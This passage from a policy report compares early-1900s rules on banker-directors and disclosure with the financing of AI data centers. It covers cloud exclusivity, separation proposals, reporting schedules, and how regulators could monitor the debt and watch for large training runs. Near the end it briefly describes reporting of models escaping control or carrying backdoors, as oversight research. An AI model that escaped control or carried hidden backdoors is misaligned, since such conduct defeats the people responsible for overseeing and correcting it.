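Section 10 let bankers stay on railroad boards, but a railroad that wanted to do more than $50,000 of business a year with a director's firm had to hold competitive bidding and accept the best offer. In practice, a banker had to choose between the board seat and the underwriting. Railroads did not sell most of their bonds by competitive bidding until 1944, when the Interstate Commerce Commission required it.

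### Did banker control do harm?

Brandeis used the New York, New Haven and Hartford Railroad to argue against banker-directors. J. P. Morgan sat on its board, and his firm sold its securities. Brandeis reported that in the nine years from July 1903, the railroad's debts and guarantees grew from about $14 million to $300 million, while the stock held by the public less than doubled. The railroad bought a suburban line with no terminal in New York for $1.5 million a mile, and in five of six years it paid more in dividends than it earned.

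He blamed this on two effects of having a banker on the board. The first was a conflict of interest, because a banker who helps decide that a railroad should issue bonds, and then buys them, has a reason to issue too many and pay too little. The second was poor judgment, because a banker who helped make a company's plans can hardly decide impartially whether it deserves credit. Brandeis wanted bankers to know everything about a borrower but have no part in running it.

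The New Haven is only one railroad, and Brandeis had campaigned against its expansion for years. DeLong (1991), in *Did J. P. Morgan's Men Add Value?*, compared 82 companies in 1911 and 1912, 20 of which had a Morgan partner on the board. The shares of those 20 were worth about 30 percent more than the other companies' shares, relative to the book value of their assets minus debts. The estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval implied by its standard error runs from about 5 percent less to 78 percent more, and one disastrous shipping company lowers the average considerably.

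The higher value came almost entirely from higher earnings. When DeLong compared companies with similar earnings, the difference fell to about 6 percent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors therefore do not seem to have paid extra just for Morgan's name. But the higher earnings could have come from better management, monopoly power, or Morgan's choosing companies already doing well, and DeLong could not separate these explanations.

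He did find examples of both good and bad influence. When the telephone company AT&T was short of money around 1907, its bankers insisted on a new president, Theodore Vail, who went on to build a national network. At International Harvester, a farm machinery maker, the Morgan partner George Perkins deposited the company's cash with Morgan's bank without interest. Perkins also tried to get Harvester to sell steel properties cheaply to U.S. Steel, another Morgan company.

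DeLong thinks Morgan's reputation limited such abuses. The firm expected to sell securities for decades, so cheating investors once could cost it more than it gained. Investors therefore had a plausible reason to trust Morgan, but the firm's concern for its reputation protected them better than it protected a railroad's customers or competitors.

### What happened when the bankers left

*Investment Banks as Corporate Monitors in the Early 20th Century United States* (Frydman and Hilt, 2016) better separates cause from effect by using the timing of section 10. Congress had postponed the section several times and voted in December 1920 to delay it another year. Wilson vetoed the bill on December 30, and section 10 took effect two days later, so the timing had little to do with how any particular railroad was performing.

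They studied 71 railroads listed on the New York Stock Exchange and compared changes at those that had relied heavily on underwriters with board seats to changes at the rest. They measured these ties as of 1913 because some bankers left their boards early. Morgan's partners, for example, announced in January 1914 that they would give up 30 directorships, hoping to head off legislation. Banks with board seats underwrote around 60 percent of railroad bonds by value before 1913, 35 percent by 1920, and almost none once section 10 applied.

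The table shows how railroads with stronger ties fared after 1921. The percentages are relative to the 1920 average for each measure.

| Measure | Result | If bankers were useful monitors | If Brandeis was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment rate | Down 28% | Down | Down |
| Debt relative to assets | Down 2–5% | Down | Down |
| Average interest rate | Up 2–5% | Up | Down |
| Market valuation | Down 2–5% | Down | Up |

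Only the last two rows help decide between the two views, because both views predict less investment and debt after the bankers left. Brandeis, who thought bankers pushed railroads into wasteful borrowing, would also have expected cheaper credit and more valuable railroads, but the opposite happened. The damage was worse at railroads with a lot of debt due soon after 1920, which suggests they had trouble raising money. The same comparison showed no effect for 79 industrial companies and utilities, which section 10 did not cover.

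The committee could have answered that bankers raised railroads' valuations by discouraging competition, so a fall in valuations would have helped shippers. Frydman and Hilt tested for this and found no additional effect at railroads whose underwriters also linked them to competitors. That weakens the objection, although they did not measure what shippers paid.

One of their results supports Brandeis. Section 10 also restricted purchases from companies that shared a director with the railroad, and railroads with such ties to equipment suppliers became somewhat more valuable after 1921. The evidence suggests that separating railroads from their underwriters hurt investors, while separating them from their suppliers may have helped. This distinction matters for AI because Google, Amazon and Broadcom all sell chips or computing capacity to a developer they finance.

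### Directors and observers at AI companies

Section 8 now bars the same person from being a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. Regulators also apply it when one firm appoints different people to the two boards. They do not have to prove that the arrangement raised prices or caused other harm. A Google executive on Anthropic's board would be an obvious target, because both companies sell AI models. An executive from a lender such as Apollo would not be, unless Apollo also had someone on a competitor's board.

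The text of section 8 does not mention board observers, who attend meetings and see the papers but cannot vote. Microsoft took an observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the board's crisis in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the companies' partnership. An observer from a competitor can learn almost as much as a director, so a rule that covers only directors does not address much of the Pujo Committee's concern about shared knowledge.

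Even a strict rule on boards would change little at Anthropic, where the financiers' influence comes from contracts. It would be more useful as a precaution, since a developer short of money might offer a board seat in exchange for funding. The railroad evidence is a reason to allow ordinary lenders on boards but keep competitors and major suppliers off them.

### Exclusive cloud agreements

The closest modern equivalent of a sole fiscal agency is a cloud agreement that requires a developer to buy all its computing capacity from one company. Two weaker kinds of agreement can have a similar effect.

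- **A right of first refusal** lets the current supplier match any competing offer. A competitor that spends months preparing a bid may lose the contract as soon as the current supplier matches it, so it has less reason to bid at all.
- **A spending commitment** requires the developer to buy a minimum amount. A developer that needs $10 billion of computing a year and has promised $8 billion to one cloud company has only $2 billion to offer anyone else.

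Section 3 of the Clayton Act restricts exclusive contracts for goods, such as chips, but does not cover services, such as cloud computing. A challenge to a cloud agreement would more likely rely on the older Sherman Act, under which the government would have to show harm to competition.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, along with some rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information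 about the developers. They did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

The agreements have since become less exclusive. Four days after the report came out, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and accepted a right of first refusal instead. It gave up the right of first refusal too in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon has now invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic has several suppliers.

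The sums have grown enormously, but Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon is only about a seventh of what it has promised to spend on computing, which leaves plenty of business for other suppliers. A smaller developer might have to promise most of its budget to one supplier to get any capacity, so limiting the share of spending a developer can commit to one supplier would be more useful than limiting the dollar amount.

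### A Glass-Steagall for AI

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wants to go much further. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 restricted underwriting by banks and forced J. P. Morgan & Co. to split into a bank and an underwriter. In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Ramzanali proposes a similar law for Congress to consider after a crash. The law would bar companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning data centers, chip factories or power plants, and from running cloud computing or chip design businesses. They could still buy computing capacity under ordinary contracts.

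By Ramzanali's account, the law would have these effects, among others:

- **Alphabet** would keep its software, including search, and sell Google Cloud and its chip and data center businesses.
- **Amazon** would separate its cloud business from its online store, and the cloud business could not own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI.
- **Microsoft** would spin off its cloud business.
- **Nvidia** would sell its stakes in dozens of AI model and application companies.
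- **OpenAI** would leave data center ventures such as Stargate and sell its stakes in the chip maker AMD and in CoreWeave.

Ramzanali argues that common ownership lets companies use profits from older businesses such as search to fund speculation in AI models, which creates demand for chips and data centers. An independent cloud company would have less reason to subsidize a developer and more reason to seek a range of customers. Developers would have to persuade outside investors that their plans made sense. These changes would weaken the circular financing that supports some of today's demand.

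The separation would also remove one of Google's strongest reasons to hold Anthropic back. An independent Google Cloud would have no models of its own to favor when chips were scarce. It would gain from backing any developer that might become a large customer, including a newcomer that today's guarantors might turn away.

But the proposal separates only models from hardware. Nothing in Ramzanali's description would make Alphabet, as a software company, sell its shares in Anthropic, so Google could remain a large investor in a direct competitor. The rule would also stop Anthropic from building and owning a data center if every cloud company refused to serve it, removing one of the few ways a rich developer can get around its suppliers.

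Ramzanali cites IBM as a precedent. In 1969, under pressure from antitrust suits, IBM began selling its software separately from its computers, and an independent software industry grew up. But IBM continued to make both, and the government later dropped its suit to break up the company. The case therefore supports separate sales at least as well as separate ownership.

He has also suggested milder alternatives to full separation. The *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), which he gave to a House subcommittee in April, lists a ban on suppliers buying shares in their customers, or a limit on how much they can own. At a minimum, he wants Congress to investigate these investments, as it investigated telecommunications companies in 2002 for swapping network capacity to inflate their revenue.

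### The cost in funding and oversight

Anthropic could probably replace the share capital it gets from its suppliers, since most of its capital already comes from other investors. Lease guarantees would be harder to replace. Lenders trust a guarantee from Alphabet largely because search advertising earns so much money, and a separate Google Cloud would have to give the same guarantee without that income. A separation law would also have to specify whether Alphabet could keep giving guarantees, because a guarantee is not ownership.

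Losing informed investors could also do harm. Google can judge far better than an insurance company whether Anthropic is using its chips well. Brandeis thought a banker could be this well informed without a seat on the board, and some railroads promised bankers information by contract. In 1913, for example, the Northern Pacific agreed to give J. P. Morgan & Co. and Deutsche Bank full information about its accounts and operations. But railroads paid more for credit when their underwriters left the board, so such contracts may not have fully replaced a board seat.

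The loss would probably be smaller now. LSE's *The interlock between company boards and investment banks in the early 1900s* reports Frydman and Hilt's view that their findings may matter most in countries where investors have little legal protection. American investors are now protected by securities laws and have much better information than in 1921. But these advantages are greatest at listed companies, and new AI developers are usually private.

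Whether less investment would be harmful depends on whether AI companies are building too much. If they are, a 28 percent fall in investment, like the one at the railroads, might save investors a great deal of money. If demand keeps up with construction, the same fall would mean fewer data centers and less competition among developers. Ramzanali's case for separation depends heavily on there being too much building, while the case for helping newcomers build depends more on demand keeping up.

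A narrower rule could keep most of the funding. Section 10 let a railroad buy from a director's firm if that firm made the best offer in open bidding, and Congress could apply the same test to developers that buy from their own investors. Google could then invest in Anthropic and sell it chips, but only by winning the bidding. Comparing bids would be harder than it was for railroad bonds, because chips differ in speed, power use and the software they run. An independent evaluator might have to judge whether the best offer had won.

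Ramzanali expects Congress to act after a crash, when separation would be easiest to pass but might do the most damage. Developers would lose their strongest guarantors just as other lenders pulled back, much like the railroads that had to refinance soon after 1920. A law passed during a boom, with several years' notice, would give developers time to find other backers while lenders were still competing for their business.

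## Disclosing who finances whom

A rule that keeps suppliers from controlling the developers they finance can work only if someone knows who finances whom. Public disclosure lets investors price bonds properly and competitors spot opportunities. Confidential reporting lets a public authority add up what hundreds of lenders are owed without exposing any of them. A one-time inquiry with power to compel evidence can also question witnesses under oath about things no form covers, such as why a bank refused a loan. The Pujo Committee was such an inquiry, but the banks kept much of the evidence from it.

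### The banks' refusal to open their books

The committee reported to the U.S. House of Representatives that it had sent a questionnaire to about 30,000 banks and trust companies in 1912. About 12,000 replied, most of them small national banks, and they left out whatever they considered confidential between a bank and its customers. Most state-chartered institutions, and the principal national banks in New York, Philadelphia, Boston and St. Louis, did not reply.

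The national banks relied on section 5241 of the federal statutes, which allowed only the courts and the officials named in the banking law to inspect them. The committee's lawyers disagreed, because this would have prevented Congress from investigating banks that Congress had created. But a lawsuit might have outlasted the committee, so Pujo introduced a bill giving either house the power to inspect the banks. The House passed it in two weeks. In July the Senate Finance Committee voted 7 to 6 against the bill, and the full Senate never voted on it.

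The committee then turned to the Comptroller of the Currency, who could order national banks to report to him. The Comptroller asked President William Howard Taft for instructions. Taft's Attorney General advised that the President was free to order the Comptroller to collect the information. Taft did not reply until December 17, six weeks after he lost the election. He released what was already on file, a fraction of what the committee needed, and declined to order more because it would put "too great a burden" on the Comptroller.

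Nine days later the committee's counsel narrowed the request to loans of at least $1 million that the main city banks had made since 1905. The committee never got this information, nor did it learn who the private bankers' corporate depositors were or which institutions had underwritten their issues. It could therefore show which bankers sat on which boards, but not whether banks favored those bankers' companies in their lending. The committee called its report "intermediate" and urged the next Congress to continue.

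Testimony made up for some of this by revealing facts that no balance sheet would have shown. George F. Baker, who ran the First National Bank of New York, could not name any security issue of $10 million or more in ten years that had gone ahead without J. P. Morgan & Co., his own bank or one of their allies. He later wrote to the committee with one example, for $13.5 million, but Morgan's firm had shared in the profits.

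Congress settled the legal question ten months after the report, with a little-noticed clause of the Federal Reserve Act that let either house, or a committee it authorized, inspect national banks.

### What the committee wanted published

The committee wanted national banks to publish their assets and lists of shareholders, but not the names of borrowers. The committee expected publication to make it harder for bankers to fill a bank they controlled with securities they were trying to sell. Henry Davison, a Morgan partner, accepted publishing the assets but opposed publishing the shareholders.

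Companies listed on a stock exchange would have had to file regular accounts for public inspection, along with details of the commissions they paid to bankers and any dealings with their own directors. An exchange that did not require this would have lost the use of the mails, telegraph and telephone for interstate business.

The Comptroller would have kept borrowers' names, debts and collateral confidential, and could have shared them with a clearing house only if a member was close to insolvency. This caution made sense after the runs of January 1908, which followed a published Clearing House notice.

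### Brandeis and the twenty years to the Securities Act

In "What Publicity Can Do", a December 1913 magazine article, Brandeis argued that every circular and advertisement for a security should state in large type what the bankers earned, what the company received and who belonged to the underwriting syndicate. He thought filing these facts with an official was almost useless. He compared his proposal to the food law, which required ingredients to be listed on the label instead of in a government file. He thought Britain's system of official filing had failed partly because investors could waive their right to the information.

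The commissions were large. The syndicate that promoted U.S. Steel took $62.5 million in cash for a few weeks' work. Morgan's firm received $5.1 million on a $170 million bond issue for a New York transit company, mostly for getting others to underwrite and sell it. Brandeis expected investors to refuse such terms once they knew about them. His main evidence was that the British public had recently bought only about a tenth of nine new issues in London. A newspaper blamed the poor sales on underwriters' commissions, but money was also tight that spring, so the commissions may not have been the reason.

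His better argument for naming the syndicate was that a buyer needs to know whether an adviser has been paid. One banker described sharing a deal among 57 participants, including a local bank president who got $10,000 of stock because customers might ask his opinion of it. Buyers need the same kind of disclosure today when a company that vouches for an AI project also owns shares in the tenant.

Congress applied these ideas to securities in general only after the crash of 1929. The Senate Banking Committee began an inquiry in 1932, dismissed two chief counsels and lost a third, who resigned when it refused him broad subpoena power. Ferdinand Pecora, a New York prosecutor, took over in January 1933. His questioning of National City Bank's executives drew wide press coverage and forced out the head of the bank. That May, Congress passed the Securities Act, which requires a company selling securities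 to the public to give buyers a prospectus that names the underwriters and their commissions. A 1934 law required listed companies to file regular reports and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Commissions seem to have stayed above what Brandeis would have thought fair. Douglas (1937), then a member of the SEC, looked at seven offerings of new shares to existing shareholders. In six of them, the underwriters had to take less than 5 percent of the issue, yet they earned commissions of about 3.5 percent. Seven offerings in a rising market are weak evidence of how risky underwriting normally was, but they suggest that companies kept paying high fees after the fees became public.

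### What investors can see of AI deals

The Securities Act exempts securities that a company does not offer to the public, and since 1990 an SEC rule has let large institutions trade such securities among themselves. Much of the debt for data centers, including River Bend's notes, is sold this way. The buyers receive a document with the main terms. Everyone else depends on the companies' announcements and the disclosures required of listed companies.

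Listed companies report the total rent on leases that have not started and the most they could owe on guarantees, and they file their most important contracts. But they can black out sensitive terms or combine many deals into one total, as the filings of Anthropic and Alphabet show.

Special purpose vehicles are harder to follow. A company generally counts a vehicle's debt as its own only if it controls the vehicle and bears much of its gains or losses. Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that off-balance-sheet deals mask companies' true financial health. That is a little too strong for Meta, which has publicly described both the Hyperion venture and its guarantee, so a careful analyst can add them to Meta's debts. But the analyst cannot find out who holds most of the vehicle's bonds, or whether those holders have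 lent to other projects that also depend on Meta.

The further investors are from a project, the less information they have about it. Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that New York and Pennsylvania state pension plans have invested in a $7 billion Blue Owl fund that helps finance Hyperion. A retired state employee could probably find out that their plan owns part of the fund, but would struggle to find out which tenants the fund relies on for rent.

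### The senators' letter and the bill that followed

On January 22, 2026, Elizabeth Warren and three other Democratic senators wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about these debts. Bessent chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US financial regulators. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, the senators asked the council to open a formal investigation. They also wanted the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that can compel disclosure, to collect data from banks, insurers, private credit funds and other lenders. They gave Bessent until February 13 to confirm that the investigation had begun. Rep. Foster's office (2025) had asked the council for a similar review in a letter two months earlier.

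The letter's figures are a good reason to collect better ones. The senators took most of their figures from newspapers. They put the gap between data center spending and the companies' own cash at $1.6 trillion through 2028, but the sources of finance they listed total $1.5 trillion.

According to the Senate Banking Committee's June press release *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026), Treasury "failed to confirm" that it would investigate. The council had a working group on AI, but FedScoop reports that the council recommended that it identify rules that kept financial companies from adopting AI. Treasury's career staff were more worried. NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers of an AI* describes a draft in which they warned that an AI downturn would spread through private credit, banks and utilities. A department spokesperson called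 the findings unvetted and said they did not represent Treasury's views. The Federal Reserve's totals in November covered part of what the senators had asked, but not who owes what to whom.

The *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (Warren and Blumenthal, 2026), proposed in June, would make the data collection compulsory. Financial companies would report the type, size, interest rate, term and collateral of their AI loans, along with the borrower's total debts, including those off its balance sheet. The council would publish a report, and the leaders of two congressional committees would receive the unredacted data. The research office could exempt banks with less than $10 billion of assets and companies with less than $500 million of exposure.

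The bill would reveal much more about losses than about control. It does not specifically require data on who guarantees a loan, who rents the building or whether the tenant has promised to buy from one supplier. The research office could add those questions, but it would have to put them to lenders, because Google and Nvidia are probably not financial companies under the law. Each lender would also report separately, so someone would have to combine the data for each project.

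The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes several ways to protect pension funds and other large investors, including stricter reporting of exposures, stricter legal duties for their managers, and making pension funds sell securities that depend on data centers. Forced selling looks like the weakest of these. It would treat a bond guaranteed by Google like a loan secured by aging chips, and it could push prices down just as the funds sold. Funds would also need better reporting to know what to sell.

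### A reporting schedule for one project

It would be simpler for the company that owns each project to file a single form when the financing closes and update it whenever an entry changes. The Pujo Committee's questionnaire is a useful model. It had a separate schedule for each kind of tie, including underwriting deals, affiliated companies and loans to the bank's own directors, and it required a bank officer's oath and the signatures of three directors.

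| Field | Public | For the authority only |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Legal owner and parent company | Investors in any fund that owns the project |
| Lenders | Names of those with 10 percent or more of the debt; totals by type for the rest | All names and amounts |
| Guarantor | Name, maximum payment, what triggers it and who bears the first losses | Fees or shares received in return |
| Tenant | Company that owes the rent and developer that uses the capacity | Price of computing |
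| Exclusivity | Any exclusive right, right of first refusal or minimum purchase | Prices and quantities |
| Collateral | Type of asset and any other lender's claim on it | Valuation and number of chips |
| Maturity | Amount due each year | Terms that let lenders demand early repayment |

Tenants and guarantors should be named publicly because every lender depends on them. The Pujo Committee wanted to keep borrowers' names private to protect ordinary bank customers. But a company that rents a multibillion-dollar data center has a much weaker claim to privacy. Smaller lenders can stay anonymous, since they have little power over a project and their clients may have good reasons to want privacy.

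Suppose three vehicles owe $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. An investor who knows only the borrowers' names would think the largest borrower owes half the debt. If the forms showed that Meta rents the first two vehicles' buildings and guarantees the rent on the third's, the investor would know that all $20 billion depends on Meta. Across many projects, the forms would show how many companies guarantee rent for AI developers and whether any of them has backed a newcomer.

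Most of the form's public entries for River Bend are already known, except the main noteholders. The only source for Anthropic's role, however, is a trade publication. The form would be more useful for projects whose owners have announced less.

### Objections to the schedule

Trade secrecy is a fair objection to publishing prices and quantities. The size of a developer's order can reveal when it plans to train its next model. Publishing prices can also hurt the customers it is supposed to help, because when there are few sellers, they can use the published prices to avoid undercutting one another. After Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices of concrete in 1993, they rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. Trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to publishing the names of the parties, which suppliers and lenders often know already.

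A list of large data centers could also help spies or saboteurs. The form does not need to include building plans, exact addresses or details of the power supply, and a campus covering hundreds of acres is hard to hide anyway. Filings for military or intelligence agency projects could go only to the authority.

The filing should add little to a large project's costs, because its lawyers already have these facts in the closing documents. Even $1 million, which seems high, would be about 0.03 percent of River Bend's notes. Tracking bondholders as they trade would cost more, so large lenders could instead report their own holdings once a quarter. Small projects could be exempted by requiring filings only for those with at least $500 million in debt.

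Evasion is a more serious problem. Baker's bank set up the First Security Company, with the same shareholders, and he agreed under questioning that it existed to do business the bank was not authorized to do. An AI company could split a campus among several vehicles, each below the minimum, or replace a guarantee with a promise to buy unsold capacity. The rule would have to count vehicles on the same site together and treat as a guarantee any promise that protects lenders if the tenant fails to pay. Congress could also bar banks and insurers from buying the debt of a project that had not filed, much as the Pujo Committee wanted to bar exchanges that did not comply from using the mail.

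Publicity may also fail to reduce the power it reveals. *The Mixed Blessings of Financial Transparency* complains that Brandeis's line about sunlight as a disinfectant has discouraged careful thought about transparency. But Brandeis himself expected publicity mainly to curb excessive charges, and he also wanted to remove bankers from boards. Google's guarantee of River Bend's rent is public, yet the project depends on Google just as much as it would if the guarantee were secret. Disclosure also does little to help a developer that cannot find a guarantor.

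Publicity has more effect when companies expect a law to follow, as Morgan's partners did when they gave up directorships before the Clayton Act. Without that threat, the schedule would probably help lenders avoid losses more than it would help a newcomer raise money.

### A congressional inquiry from January 2027

Filings would not show which projects financiers had turned down, because only projects that raise money lead to filings. Only an inquiry could collect that evidence, by demanding rejected proposals and the messages lenders exchanged about them. A subpoena would also help a developer that wanted to talk but was afraid to offend its suppliers.

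Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Warren is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which employed Pecora (PYMNTS, *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks*, 2026). Nvidia is already a subject of the committee's hearings, where Warren questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3 (Curi, *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment*, 2026). *Will Democrats Broaden the Nvidia Probe?* (Dayen, 2026) notes that Huang's earlier closed-door testimony had not focused on Nvidia's business model, and that Democrats could change this. The committee has also shown that it will use its powers against the administration by subpoenaing the commerce secretary, who agreed to testify in public on December 17 (Carter, *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick*, 2026).

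An inquiry into AI finance therefore looks quite possible, but nobody has announced one. Warren also co-wrote an October report accusing technology companies of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of data centers (Popli, 2026, *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers*).

The political situation is much like that of 1912, when a Democratic House needed information from a Republican administration. Warren and Blumenthal's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends. If they reintroduce it, it will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and it would still rely on Treasury to collect the data. A committee can subpoena lenders, guarantors and developers without the President's agreement. It would benefit from starting early, since companies can fight subpoenas in court and the new Congress lasts only two years.

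## Monitoring by a public authority

A congressional inquiry would last two years at most, while River Bend's notes run until 2042. Following debts for that long requires monitoring, in which a public body continually collects and analyzes data and may act on what it finds. The power to act distinguishes monitoring from disclosure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that can fail at any step. In compute finance, US authorities see only part of the lending, and most of their powers don't extend beyond the financial industry.

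### What US authorities can do now

Bank examination is the strongest power. Federal examiners can read a bank's loan files, question its officers and order it to stop an unsafe practice or hold more capital. Large banks also file quarterly accounts on a form that the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* cites as a source. For its stress tests, the Federal Reserve collects details of each of their corporate loans of $1 million or more, the kind of record the Pujo Committee never obtained.

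Examiners have more trouble with indirect lending. They can see a bank's loan to a private credit fund but may not see where the fund lends the money next. Banks had committed over $2.8 trillion of credit to other financial institutions by the second quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). At the Federal Reserve's October meeting, several officials worried that supervisors' data "may not fully capture" the risks to banks from such lending.

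The Financial Stability Oversight Council can put a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. This requires two-thirds of the council's votes, including the Treasury Secretary's, and at least 85 percent of the company's revenue or assets must come from financial activities. An investment firm such as Apollo might qualify, but Nvidia and Google would not, no matter how many leases they guarantee. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. A court overturned MetLife's designation, and the council had rescinded the other three by 2018.

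The Office of Financial Research can order financial companies to report data and back the order with a subpoena, but it cannot make a lender change its behavior. Its director is a nonvoting member of the council. In 2024, about two years after a pilot, the office adopted a rule to collect daily data on a poorly understood part of the short-term lending market. It could probably build a similar dataset on data center loans.

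It is unclear whether the Financial Stability Oversight Council will monitor debt for data centers. In his letter in the council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the council would consider whether financial rules held back economic growth. He announced four new workstreams, including one on credit markets, but none is specifically about debt for data centers.

### The Bank of England's committee

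The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the whole UK financial system. It sets an extra layer of capital for banks, and it can direct the two main financial regulators to use certain tools or recommend that the government make changes. A Treasury official attends its meetings but cannot vote. UK law also lets the Bank demand information from some firms it does not regulate, such as fund managers, if the information is relevant to financial stability.

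In its November 2026 report, the committee warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026)). It did not ask banks for more capital in response. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the committee kept the extra layer of capital at 2 percent, and Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that it planned to reduce some minimum requirements.

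This is less inconsistent than it looks, because the committee can recognize a danger without having a suitable tool to reduce it. A higher UK requirement would hardly affect a data center in Louisiana, since a British bank lending there would normally apply the US rate for this layer of capital, which the Federal Reserve has kept at zero.

The two central banks also measure different things. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve's figure, over $680 billion by October, covers a much wider group of borrowers. It includes bonds like River Bend's that large institutions can trade among themselves, but EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that the figure leaves out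 securities placed directly with investors. A monitor would need a single definition to add up figures from different countries.

### What each authority could learn about one data center

Suppose a private credit fund, rather than bond investors, had lent River Bend's $3.25 billion, borrowing $1 billion of it from a large US bank and selling $500 million of the loan to a life insurer. As in the real project, Hut 8 owns the building, Fluidstack rents it, Google guarantees the rent and Anthropic uses the capacity.

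| Authority | What it could learn | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | The bank's $1 billion loan and what the fund told the bank about River Bend | The insurer's share |
| State insurance regulators | The insurer's $500 million share and its credit rating | The bank's loan to the fund |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | The fund's total borrowing, and the loan agreement if it inspected the fund's manager | How much other lenders rely on Google |
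| Office of Financial Research | All three lenders' positions, the tenant and the guarantor, if it ordered reports | Documents that only Google, Fluidstack or Anthropic has |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Whatever its members and the research office share | Whatever they have not collected |
| Financial Policy Committee | The role of any UK bank or fund manager | Almost everything else, unless US authorities help |

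The Office of Financial Research could reconstruct most of the financing, because the lenders would have copies of the lease and the guarantee. There is no public sign that it has tried this for data centers.

None of these authorities would learn what Anthropic did with the chips. A separate lender for the chips would know how many there were, but would have little reason to record whether Anthropic used them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

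### Preventing a credit crisis and watching for training runs

Proposals to monitor AI infrastructure often combine two goals, preventing a credit crisis and getting early warning of very large training runs. The same records can help with both, but the two goals call for different decisions.

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls a financial system stable if it can provide households, communities and businesses with the financing they need even after a shock. By this definition, a data center's bankruptcy matters to a financial monitor only if the losses make it harder for others to borrow. The monitor would have little reason for concern if Alphabet paid cash for a one-gigawatt cluster and trained the world's most capable model on it. It could be very concerned about fifty half-empty, debt-financed data centers doing routine cloud work, though an authority watching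 for dangerous models might have no interest in them.

The two aims can also conflict. If an authority stopped a dangerous training run, the developer might lose revenue it needed for rent, and its lenders might lose money. An authority also responsible for the lenders would have a reason to let the run continue. It would also have to monitor training runs more often than debt, since quarterly figures are adequate for most long-term debt but a training run can begin and end within a quarter.

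### Can loans give early warning of a training run?

Governments already have other ways to look for large training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will cross it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that many models on the market already exceed the threshold, that more efficient training has made it a weaker test, and that it can miss smaller systems on which critical infrastructure depends.

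A large cluster reaches the threshold quickly. Suppose each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, and performs 10^15 useful operations a second. River Bend's 245 megawatts could then run about 122,500 chips, which would perform 10^25 operations in just under 23 hours. A one-gigawatt cluster would need less than six hours.

Financing gives a public authority much more notice. Hut 8 announced the River Bend lease in December 2025, and the campus is still under construction a year later.

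| Record | When it usually becomes available | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease or loan | A year or more before the cluster runs | Location, size, tenant and backers | Clusters bought with cash, and what the chips will do |
| Chip orders and deliveries | Months before | Type and number of chips, and who bought them | Later rentals, and what the chips will do |
| Developer's compute report | Shortly before, during or after training | Size of the training run | Runs that the developer conceals or undercounts |

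Early notice is of limited use if most warnings are false. A developer can use a new cluster to serve customers, run thousands of small experiments or train one very large model, and it may not decide until the cluster is ready. It can also spread one training run over several data centers, none of which looks unusual alone. A loan therefore gives the authority good reason to ask a developer about its plans, though it is weak evidence that a training run is coming.

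A public authority would learn little from the financing records of a company like Anthropic, whose largest deals are already public. It would learn more when a tenant's identity is not public, as with the frontier developer that signed Hut 8's December lease, because lenders to such a project usually insist on knowing who will pay the rent. It would learn nothing from financing records about a government or a rich company that paid cash.

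### Mehta's buffers for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies bank regulation to the risks of AI models rather than to the debt that finances them. "Macro-prudential" rules address risks that build up across an industry, even when each company looks safe on its own. The proposal borrows mainly from Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis, which require more capital against riskier assets. It covers models that developers use internally because these are often the most capable, and because most AI rules apply only when a company releases a product.

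Developers' testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would tell a government coordinator about problems such as dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and hidden faults like backdoors. The coordinator would send each report to a working group that had already planned how to respond, for example by cutting the model off from a network.

Each report would have four parts:

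- **Deployment:** whether the developer uses the model for internal research, in internal production or in a preview for outsiders.
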